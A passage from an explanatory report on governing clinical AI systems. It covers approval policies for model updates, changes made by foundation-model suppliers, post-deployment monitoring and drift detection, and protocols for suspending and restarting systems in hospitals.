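The third option is to keep a frozen reference version, usually the first one authorised, and compare every update with it on the same cases. US law already uses this idea when a company seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to a competitor's. If the competitor's device has a change control plan, the company must compare its own device with the version that preceded any changes made under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it separately.

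A frozen version makes slow changes visible and gives the hospital something to return to if an update goes wrong, but it becomes outdated. If a new blood thinner comes into use, the frozen version may not recognise its name, and an update could beat it by a wide margin while still performing badly. The test cases therefore have to include current patients, and clinicians should sometimes check whether the frozen version is still good enough to use as a reference.

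These options work best together because a body can set limits on the behaviour it knows about, send changes in values to the panel, and use the frozen version to look for anything else.

### How small losses add up

Suppose the draft plan had compared each update with the version just before it, and had allowed the share of bleeds caught (the sensitivity) to fall by 1 percentage point each time. If the first version catches 90% and every update loses the full point, the eighth update catches only 82%. Every update would have passed its test, but the number of bleeds missed in every 1,000 would have risen from 100 to 180, an increase that no regulator or hospital had agreed to.

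Bio-creep is a term from drug research for treatment getting gradually worse over a series of successful trials. A trial may aim to show only that a new drug isn't much worse than the existing one, perhaps because the new drug is cheaper or easier to take. If the new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, the next drug can be slightly worse again. Feng and colleagues think the risk is greater for software, because software makers can produce updates much faster than drug companies can produce new drugs.

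A model can get worse even if every update has to improve something. Feng and colleagues studied a rule under which an update had to be better on either sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly clears) and could lose no more than 5 points on the other. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated. Each update looks like a reasonable trade on its own, but after two of them both measures are 1.25 points lower than before.

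A frozen reference and a 2-point limit would stop the chatbot's decline at the third update, because 87% is 3 points below the original 90%. In practice, a test on a limited number of patients would sometimes pass the third update and sometimes reject an earlier one.

### How useless updates pass

Bio-creep can happen even if every test gives the right answer. Testing many updates creates a different problem, because a useless update may pass by chance. Suppose a maker tests 20 updates that make no difference, each for improvement at the usual 5% level. Each has a 95% chance of correctly failing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes as an improvement is about 64%.

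A useless update can do harm because staff have to learn the new version, and its apparent improvement may persuade other hospitals to buy it. Harmful updates can also pass by chance. An update that is exactly as bad as the plan's limit has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, and a maker that keeps submitting slightly different versions will probably get one to pass.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the 20 tests, so that each uses 0.25%. The chance of accepting at least one useless update then falls to about 5%, but each test needs roughly twice as many patients to have the same chance of detecting a real improvement.

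The problem grows if each hospital gets its own version, as a change control plan can allow. Fifty hospitals with four updates a year would produce 200 tests a year, and about ten would pass by chance even if none of the updates had any effect. Local versions could also learn local habits, such as when doctors usually start vasopressin.

If the same test cases are reused, the maker learns from each pass or fail which kinds of update do well on them, even if it never sees the cases. After a dozen attempts, an update may work better on those 2,620 conversations than with patients. The outside group in the draft plan should therefore replace some of the cases every year. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by testing each proposed version only on data collected after the maker had proposed it.

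### Approval policies that guard against both

Feng and colleagues compared several policies for approving updates automatically. The two simplest compare each proposed version with either the last one approved or the first. A stricter policy, called aACP-BAC, compares each proposed version with every version approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any period of 15 rounds. Each new test uses up part of this allowance, and the maker gets that part back once the test is no longer within the period. A maker that proposed one update in each round could test each at a significance level of only about 1.3% instead of 5%.

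The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end of two simulations. In one, each proposed update was slightly worse than the version in use. In the other, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better.

| Policy | Proposals gradually get worse | Proposals get better and worse |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
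| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with limited errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update only with the last version led to bio-creep in the first simulation, with a loss of about 7 points. Comparing only with the first version, the frozen reference, prevented this but did badly in the second simulation, because an update could lose most of the earlier gains and still beat the original. A hospital whose chatbot has improved from 90% to 96% shouldn't accept an update that takes it back to 91%, so the draft plan ought to require a comparison with the best approved version as well as the first.

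The strict policy came close to the best result in both simulations, but it delays good updates. In another simulation, where every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under the strict policy, 77.1% when the maker had to beat only the last version, and 79.0% when it could release everything. Feng and colleagues also tried a more lenient version that gives the maker extra allowance whenever an update proves clearly better. It prevented bio-creep about as well as the strict policy and did slightly better when the improvements were large.

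These results depend on conditions staying fairly stable. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the versions change over time, so that a worse model sometimes looked better for a while, the strict policy did worse than making no updates. Its average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for the first version left alone. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) starts from the fact that the earlier guarantees hold only if all the data come from the same unchanging population. However, a changing population is one of the main reasons to update a clinical system.

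Applying the policies also requires knowing which patients were really ill. For the headache chatbot, live data would be misleading, because patients who go to hospital get a scan, while many of those told to wait never get a diagnosis. A version that told more people to wait could therefore appear to miss fewer bleeds. The maker would have to telephone a random sample of patients a few weeks later, or rely on test cases with known outcomes.

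Feng and colleagues left out devices that recommend treatment, so none of this applies directly to the vasopressin rule. There are no known right answers to test new versions of the rule against, so an automatic update policy could not compare them reliably. A medical body should therefore keep the rule locked between trials.

Even for diagnostic devices, Feng and colleagues concluded that no automatic policy they studied could both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between. This seems sensible for the headache chatbot, particularly because experts reading real conversations might notice if it had started to dismiss frightened patients.

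### When the supplier changes the model

The rules so far assume that the maker decides when its product changes, but sometimes the supplier of the foundation model decides. The FDA's 2024 briefing for its advisers acknowledged that generative products may rely on models "meant to change rapidly and often". The supplier may be improving the model for programmers or students without knowing that the new version is less likely to send headache patients to hospital.

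Innolitics advises makers to negotiate version pinning and notice of changes now. Pinning means that the product keeps using one named version of the model until the maker chooses to move. It gives the maker time to test, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, and a pinned model also keeps any fault that the supplier has since repaired. The contract should therefore cover more than the version number:

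- a date before which the supplier won't retire the version
- several months in which the old and new versions are both available, so that the maker can compare them
- notice of changes to safety filters and built-in instructions, which can alter replies even when the model is pinned
- immediate notice of any serious fault, including one that the supplier hasn't yet repaired
- permission for the maker to pass all of these notices on to hospitals

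A small company may not have the bargaining power to get these terms. It could instead run a downloadable model on its own computers, where nobody else can change it, though that model may not be as good. If the company can get neither the notice nor a model it can run itself, a hospital would be wise not to use its product where a wrong answer could be fatal.

When the supplier releases a new version, the maker should repeat the full test, not just a few sample questions. The hospital should also repeat its own tests of whether the assistant follows its principles, because the same written text can improve one model and make another worse. A change control plan could list "moving to the supplier's next model" as a planned change, but the maker can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet, and the FDA prefers specific, limited changes. A regulator could reasonably accept such an entry only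 if the protocol required nearly as much evidence as the original application.

Suppliers may make some changes without notice. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch them. Nightly tests are easy to run, but the problem of repeated testing arises again. If an unchanged model has a 5% chance of failing each night's test, the maker will get about 18 false alarms a year and may start to ignore them. With a 0.1% chance, the maker would get one about every three years but would take longer to notice a small decline. The maker could use the stricter level for an automatic alarm and have someone check the monthly average for smaller changes.

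In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks what makers should do about changes that a supplier initiates. It also suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, through which a supplier could give the agency confidential information about its model. According to Innolitics, the file could include the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, known failures in health care, and commitments to give notice of updates. A chatbot's maker could refer to the file in its own application if the supplier agreed. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use.

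Master files could spare suppliers from answering the same questions for every customer, and the agency could learn about faults that a small maker would never discover. But if the file is confidential, the hospital probably won't see it, and the maker may not either. A commitment to announce updates is also less useful to them in the file than in a contract, which they could enforce.

It isn't clear that many suppliers would take part. The FDA recognises that they have "limited incentive to disclose" this information, since medical products are probably a small part of their business. Innolitics thinks openness could help a supplier attract medical customers. The FDA could strengthen that incentive by asking for more testing, and more frequent retesting, of products whose suppliers have filed nothing. Makers would then have a reason to prefer suppliers that file.

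## Monitoring the system in use and deciding when to stop it

A system can get worse even if nobody updates it, because its patients or the care around it change. A hospital will notice this change, called drift, only if somebody is measuring the system's performance. In *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) describe how Stanford Health Care checks whether each system is running properly, whether its output is still accurate, and whether clinicians and patients still benefit. For each measure, a plan states when staff will review it, who must act if it changes, and what they should do.

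### What to measure

No single measure is enough, because each misses something important.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by patient group | The headache chatbot misses more bleeds in patients over 80 | Problems in groups too small to measure |
| Calibration by patient group | Of patients given a 20% risk, 35% deteriorate | Errors that treatment hides |
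| Overrides | Clinicians have started rejecting the advice | Errors that clinicians accept |
| Random clinician review | Unsafe replies that nobody complained about | Rare errors and delayed harms |
| Repeated benchmark | The supplier has changed the model | Changes in the patients |
| Patient outcomes | Patients do no better than before | The reason |
| Complaints and incident reports | Problems that nobody thought to measure | Patients who never learn of the error |

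Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens. It can fail while a model still ranks patients correctly. If every patient's true risk doubled, the ranking would stay the same, but a patient with a predicted risk of 15% would have a true risk of 30%. In a simulation by Chakraborty, the usual measure of ranking (the AUC) stayed at about 0.83 for a year, while the average calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.12.

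Workload can also change while accuracy stays the same. Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, uses the example of software that reads heart tracings and suggests an ultrasound scan for patients who may have a weak heart. Suppose the software detects 90% of weak hearts and correctly clears 90% of other patients. If 2% of patients have a weak heart, the hospital does about six scans for each case it finds. If the hospital starts screening healthier patients, of whom 1% have a weak heart, it does 12 scans for each case.

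Override rates may fall because the system's advice has improved or because busy clinicians have stopped checking it, so a hospital also needs independent review. Clinicians can't read everything, though. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one company's software drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. Developers therefore use AI judges to score the output, but in one study of eight judge designs, the judges were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. Omissions, such as leaving out a doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, could become more common while the judge's scores stayed the same.

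Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of the outputs that the judge didn't flag. The clinicians shouldn't see the judge's verdict first, because it could sway them. In a study of mammograms, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. The judge may also change when its supplier updates it. A hospital can check for this by having the judge rescore the same clinician-labelled cases, but it also needs new cases to find out whether the judge still works for current patients.

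### How long it takes to notice a decline

Suppose a screening system used to catch 90% of cases and now catches only 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a hospital needs about 250 confirmed cases:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 252

If 2% of patients have the condition, that means screening about 12,600 patients. A hospital that screens 50 patients a day sees one case a day, so it would need more than eight months. In that time, the system would miss about 13 more patients than it would have before. For a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, the same test would take nearly seven years. A larger failure, such as a fall to 70%, would show up after about 20 cases, or three weeks.

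These figures assume that the hospital learns about every case, so they are too optimistic if patients the system wrongly clears are never diagnosed.

Hospitals can detect a decline faster by pooling their results. Ten hospitals of this size would need about 25 days. Hospitals can also watch for changes they can measure without a diagnosis. If the system used to flag 10% of patients and now flags 5%, about 180 patients are enough to show the drop, which takes under four days. Such a drop is a good reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the system has got worse.

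Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that monitoring should use formal tests with known error rates, because current checks are often manual and sporadic. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is one such test. The hospital keeps a running total that never goes below zero, adding 7 points for each missed case and subtracting 1 for each case caught. If the system catches 90% of cases, the total tends to fall by 0.2 points per case (0.1 × 7 − 0.9 × 1), so it stays fairly low. At 85% the total tends to rise by 0.2 points per case, and at 50% by 3. An alarm goes off when the total reaches a limit, which the hospital sets according to how many false alarms it can tolerate. Because the hospital updates the total after each case, staff don't have to wait for an annual review to discover a sudden failure.

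### How a system changes its own evidence

Suppose a hospital uses software that alerts staff when a patient's risk of deteriorating is above 25%. Of 1,000 patients it flags, 400 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff give all 1,000 the extra treatment, and only 200 deteriorate.

The records now show a risk of 20%. If the developer retrains the model on them without accounting for the treatment, the model will estimate a 20% risk for similar patients, which is below the threshold, and stop flagging them. Without the treatment, about 400 of the next 1,000 will deteriorate. Retraining on those patients' records would bring the alerts back, and the cycle could start again.

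The problem can occur even without retraining. A comparison of the original predictions with the outcomes would show that 40% of flagged patients were predicted to deteriorate but only 20% did. The hospital might conclude that the alert is inaccurate and switch it off, even though fewer patients deteriorated because the alert worked.

Conversely, a harmful model can look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare some patients with terminal cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. The hospital uses a model to predict survival and gives radiotherapy only to patients who are likely to live for six months. It therefore withholds treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours, because their outlook is worse, even though these tumours respond better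 to radiotherapy.

Suppose that when everyone received radiotherapy, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours and 70% of those with slow-growing ones lived at least six months. Under the new policy, the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the first group, and their survival falls to 20%, while the second group's stays at 70%. If the two groups are the same size, the model's AUC rises from about 0.65 to 0.75. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the patients who benefited most from radiotherapy no longer receive it.

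A change in AUC can therefore indicate either benefit or harm. van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed simple cases in which doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one. If doctors had treated no one and the model leads them to treat high-risk patients, a fall in AUC indicates benefit and a rise indicates harm. If they had treated everyone and the model leads them to stop treating low-risk patients, the reverse is true. They also showed that a model that is well calibrated both before and after it starts guiding treatment is useless for those decisions, because it hasn't changed any outcomes. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the results are a good reason not to treat stable accuracy as proof of safety.

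The direction of an error can still be informative. If treatment helps, flagged patients should do better than the model predicted. If they do worse, successful treatment can't be the explanation, so the hospital should investigate quickly.

### Recording treatment, holding out patients and randomising

There are three main ways to get more reliable evidence, and they differ in what they ask of patients.

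| Remedy | What the hospital does | What it can learn | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record treatment | Logs each alert and what staff did next | The risk with and without treatment, if the records show why staff treated some patients | Nobody loses treatment, but a wrong analysis could harm later patients |
| Hold out some patients | Hides the alert for a small random group | What happens under ordinary care | Some patients may deteriorate whom the alert would have helped |
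| Randomise treatment | Lets chance choose between acceptable treatments | Whether the predictions are right under each treatment | Some patients get the treatment that turns out to be worse |

Hospitals should always record treatment, but these records alone may not be enough to estimate the risk without treatment. Suppose staff treat 800 of the 1,000 flagged patients and do not treat the 200 who look well. If 40 of those 200 deteriorate, the risk without treatment appears to be 20%, although it is 40% for the whole group. Statisticians can correct for this only if staff recorded what made those patients look well. If staff trust the alert and treat everyone it flags, there are no untreated patients to compare.

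Holding out patients avoids this problem. If the hospital hides the alert for 50 of the 1,000 and staff don't notice the danger themselves, about 20 of the 50 will deteriorate instead of 10. Even from this small group, the hospital could estimate that the true risk is between roughly 28% and 54%, which is enough to show that the retrained model's 20% is too low. But about 10 patients would suffer avoidable harm. This is easier to justify when the alert is new, since nobody knows yet whether it helps. Once a trial has shown that it does, withholding it to get cleaner data means harming some patients for the benefit of later ones. The hospital should therefore fix the size and end date of the group in advance, ask an ethics committee to approve it, and tell patients about it.

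Randomising treatment is most acceptable near the threshold, where the benefit and harm of treating are about equal. A hospital could randomise patients with a predicted risk between 23% and 27% and treat everyone above that range. But the hospital would learn little about patients at much higher risk.

Randomising also doesn't always help. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians could give each patient a follow-up appointment. Monitoring that ignored the effect of these appointments was sometimes the fastest method to detect a problem and sometimes one of the slowest. Randomising sped up detection when the model had become less accurate for patients who got an appointment, but slowed it when the model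 had become less accurate for those who didn't. This was because most patients in the ordinary records hadn't received an appointment, and randomising moved some of them into the other group.

For this model, Feng and colleagues thought it reasonable to use ordinary records to check whether the predictions were too extreme for any group of patients. That method assumes the records contain all the important reasons for a clinician's choice, which nobody can verify from the records alone. It would be sensible for a hospital to record treatment throughout, hold out a small group when it introduces an alert of uncertain benefit, and randomise only where clinicians are unsure what to do.

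### What continuous monitoring found in Hyperscribe

Hyperscribe is an AI agent built into an electronic health record. It listens to consultations and turns them into entries such as diagnoses and prescriptions. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hyperscribe's maker, Canvas Medical, combined user comments with tests of each new version, error logs and cost tracking.

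Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 cases, 736 from real consultations and 87 synthetic. The developers ran seven versions of the system on every case, and a language model scored about 57,000 notes. The median score rose from 84% to about 95%. The first four versions, which included changes to the prompts and data formats, all scored between 83% and 84%. The improvement came with the fifth version, when the developers moved to newer foundation models, so much of the gain seems to have come from the suppliers of those models.

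Users also submitted 107 comments between September and December 2025. Error reports fell from 79% of comments to 30%, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. The comments revealed problems that the rubrics had missed, such as users being unable to stop a paused recording. One clinician reported that the agent had recorded a father's psychiatric history as the patient's own. After the developers rewrote the instructions for identifying speakers and switched transcription software, similar complaints became rare.

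The study is good evidence that a company can find and fix errors continuously, but weaker evidence that patients were safer. The percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December, and the early users who commented may not have been typical. The developers tested every version on the same 823 cases, so the later scores may partly reflect changes that suited those cases. The study didn't measure patient outcomes, and Canvas Medical funded it and employed several of the researchers.

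The clinicians spent 919 hours on the rubrics, and testing each version cost about $3,600 in computing. Yet the study gives no rule for switching Hyperscribe off. In its list of investigation types, it gives "cross-patient data contamination" with an unclear cause as an example of a complex problem. If that means one patient's information could enter another's record, a hospital should suspend the system immediately and then investigate.

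### Whether hospitals can do this work

Few hospitals are prepared to monitor AI on this scale, and makers often don't plan for it. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that radiology has the largest share of FDA-approved AI tools, but most of those in use lack robust monitoring. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement says most health systems don't have the staff or money to monitor AI comprehensively.

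If clinicians spend three minutes reviewing each output and review 100 outputs per system each week, one system takes five hours a week. Ten systems take 50 hours, which is more than one full-time job, not counting time spent investigating problems.

Guidance for hospitals mostly deals with who is responsible. IHI describes organisations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, recommends a named steward for each model and a safety board that includes clinical and technical leaders. Ngwu accepts that the structure will vary with a hospital's size, but says every hospital needs a named owner, documented evidence, a tested response plan and the authority to stop the system.

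A small hospital might reasonably begin with a few measures. *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how the University of California, San Francisco, chose its first measures through a rapid consensus process, which it tested on an AI scribe. The university gave priority to measures that were feasible and dealt with immediate concerns such as safety, equity and the effect on staff. Small hospitals could also share reviewers or require the maker to pay for independent monitoring. If a hospital can't arrange even basic monitoring, it should use fewer systems or limit them to low-risk tasks.

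Regulators haven't settled what counts as enough monitoring. In September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and what should trigger a reassessment. The request created no new requirements, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) explains. A hospital therefore can't assume the maker has a duty to monitor the device, and should write its monitoring terms into the purchase contract.

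### A stopping protocol

Hospitals should decide when to stop a system before they start using it. After a failure, the maker will want to protect its product, and managers may hesitate to turn off something that staff rely on. A protocol for the headache chatbot or the ward alert might use these triggers:

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| A patient suffers serious harm that the system may have caused | Suspend it the same day |
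| One patient's information appears in another's record | Suspend it the same day and preserve the logs |
| A new version fails a dangerous test case that the old one passed | Restore the old version the same day |
| The CUSUM total for missed cases crosses its limit | Have a clinician check every output while staff investigate |
| Results for one patient group fall below the agreed minimum | Stop using it for that group and offer another service |
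| Monitoring data stop arriving, or nobody knows which version is running | Suspend it until staff have fixed the problem |
| The maker goes out of business or stops supporting it | Begin a planned withdrawal |

The last trigger is a "sunset" clause, which *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests for systems that keep changing and that nobody can monitor properly. Permission to use such a system would expire after a short period unless it passed its tests again. The paper also recommends having a removal plan ready.

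Any clinician should be able to ignore the system for their own patient and report why. A named safety officer, with a deputy on call at night, should be able to suspend it throughout the hospital without waiting for a committee or the maker's consent. Restarting it should require approval from a group that includes clinicians, technical staff and patients. It's safer to make stopping easier than restarting, because a mistaken suspension is usually simpler to correct than a mistaken decision to keep the system running.

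Suspending the system can still cause harm. If the ward alert flags 10 patients a day and treatment prevents two of them from deteriorating, two more patients could deteriorate each day the alert is off. The limits for ambiguous triggers should account for this harm, especially if a trial has shown that the system helps.

**Fallback care.** For the headache chatbot, the fallback might be a nurse's telephone line. If 100 people use the chatbot each day and a call takes ten minutes, the hospital needs about 17 hours of nursing time a day. It should arrange this in advance and hold an unannounced drill at least once a year. The fallback also matters when the hospital suspends only an AI judge. If the judge stops dangerous replies or sends urgent cases to a clinician, patients are less protected without it, so Abou Mrad and colleagues want hospitals to check the fallback before turning the judge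 off. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) argues that systems that learn during use need fallback methods as well as monitoring, because failures can spread quickly and unnoticed.

The hospital should keep the last safe version ready for rollback and test it regularly on current cases, because it may no longer work with the hospital's records or its supplier may have withdrawn the underlying model. Restoring it doesn't undo what the faulty version has already done, so staff have to search the logs for affected patients, correct their records, and keep the incorrect entries out of future training data.

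**Notice to patients.** Anyone who may still be in danger should hear from the hospital the same day, even if the cause is unclear. If the chatbot wrongly told people taking blood thinners to wait, nurses should call them and ask about their symptoms. People who are no longer at risk can get a letter explaining what happened, what the hospital has corrected, and how to speak to someone. If the hospital can't identify the affected patients, it should publish a notice.

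**Conditions for restart.** The hospital should restart the system only after investigators have found the cause and tested the repair on new cases. It should then run in shadow deployment before a small share of patients use it, with clinicians reading every output. DiMe's escalation steps are to pause, recalibrate and finally retire a system. A deadline helps ensure that a pause leads to a decision. For example, if nobody has found the cause after 90 days, the hospital could retire the system unless the restart group agrees to a short extension.

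### Testing the protocol on two failures

The First Hospital of Hebei Medical University in China temporarily suspended an AI system because it was unclear who had authority over updates to the model. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions the suspension in its account of an 18-month project covering patient triage, cancer treatment and drug dosing. It doesn't specify which of the three systems was suspended, for how long, or what happened to patients in the meantime.

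The draft protocol would have missed this problem because it suspends a system only if nobody knows which version is running, and staff may know the version but disagree about who can change it. The hospital should therefore also suspend a system when it is unclear who has authority over updates. The fallback would depend on the system. A nurse could take over triage and the cancer specialists could meet without the AI's advice, while the dosing service might need laboratory measurements of drug levels. The Hebei hospital made one laboratory responsible for its AI systems before it used them widely, but it was still developing its standard records of model versions during the project. Naming a responsible body doesn't settle who may approve an update, so a hospital should write that down as well.

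The second failure involved software that warns of sepsis. Chakraborty, citing earlier analyses, says that several systems installed before COVID-19 underestimated the risk for patients with unusual inflammation during the pandemic. Some of these patients waited too long for more intensive care. The systems' overall AUC stayed fairly stable, so a hospital that monitored only AUC could easily have missed the problem.

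Checking calibration by patient group would have been more useful only if the hospital had chosen the right groups, and before 2020 nobody would have listed patients with COVID-19. The hospital could instead have watched for sudden changes in laboratory results and in the share of patients flagged, then had clinicians review a random sample of patients the system hadn't flagged. If these patients were deteriorating more often than predicted, successful treatment couldn't explain it.

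Suspending the system, the protocol's usual response, might have made things worse, because the main problem was the patients it missed, and many of its alerts may still have been correct. It would probably have been safer to keep the alerts, tell staff not to be reassured when there wasn't one, and return to regular bedside checks for all patients. Those checks need nurses, who were in short supply for the same reason that the software was failing. A hospital should therefore test its fallback assuming that many staff are ill and the wards are full.
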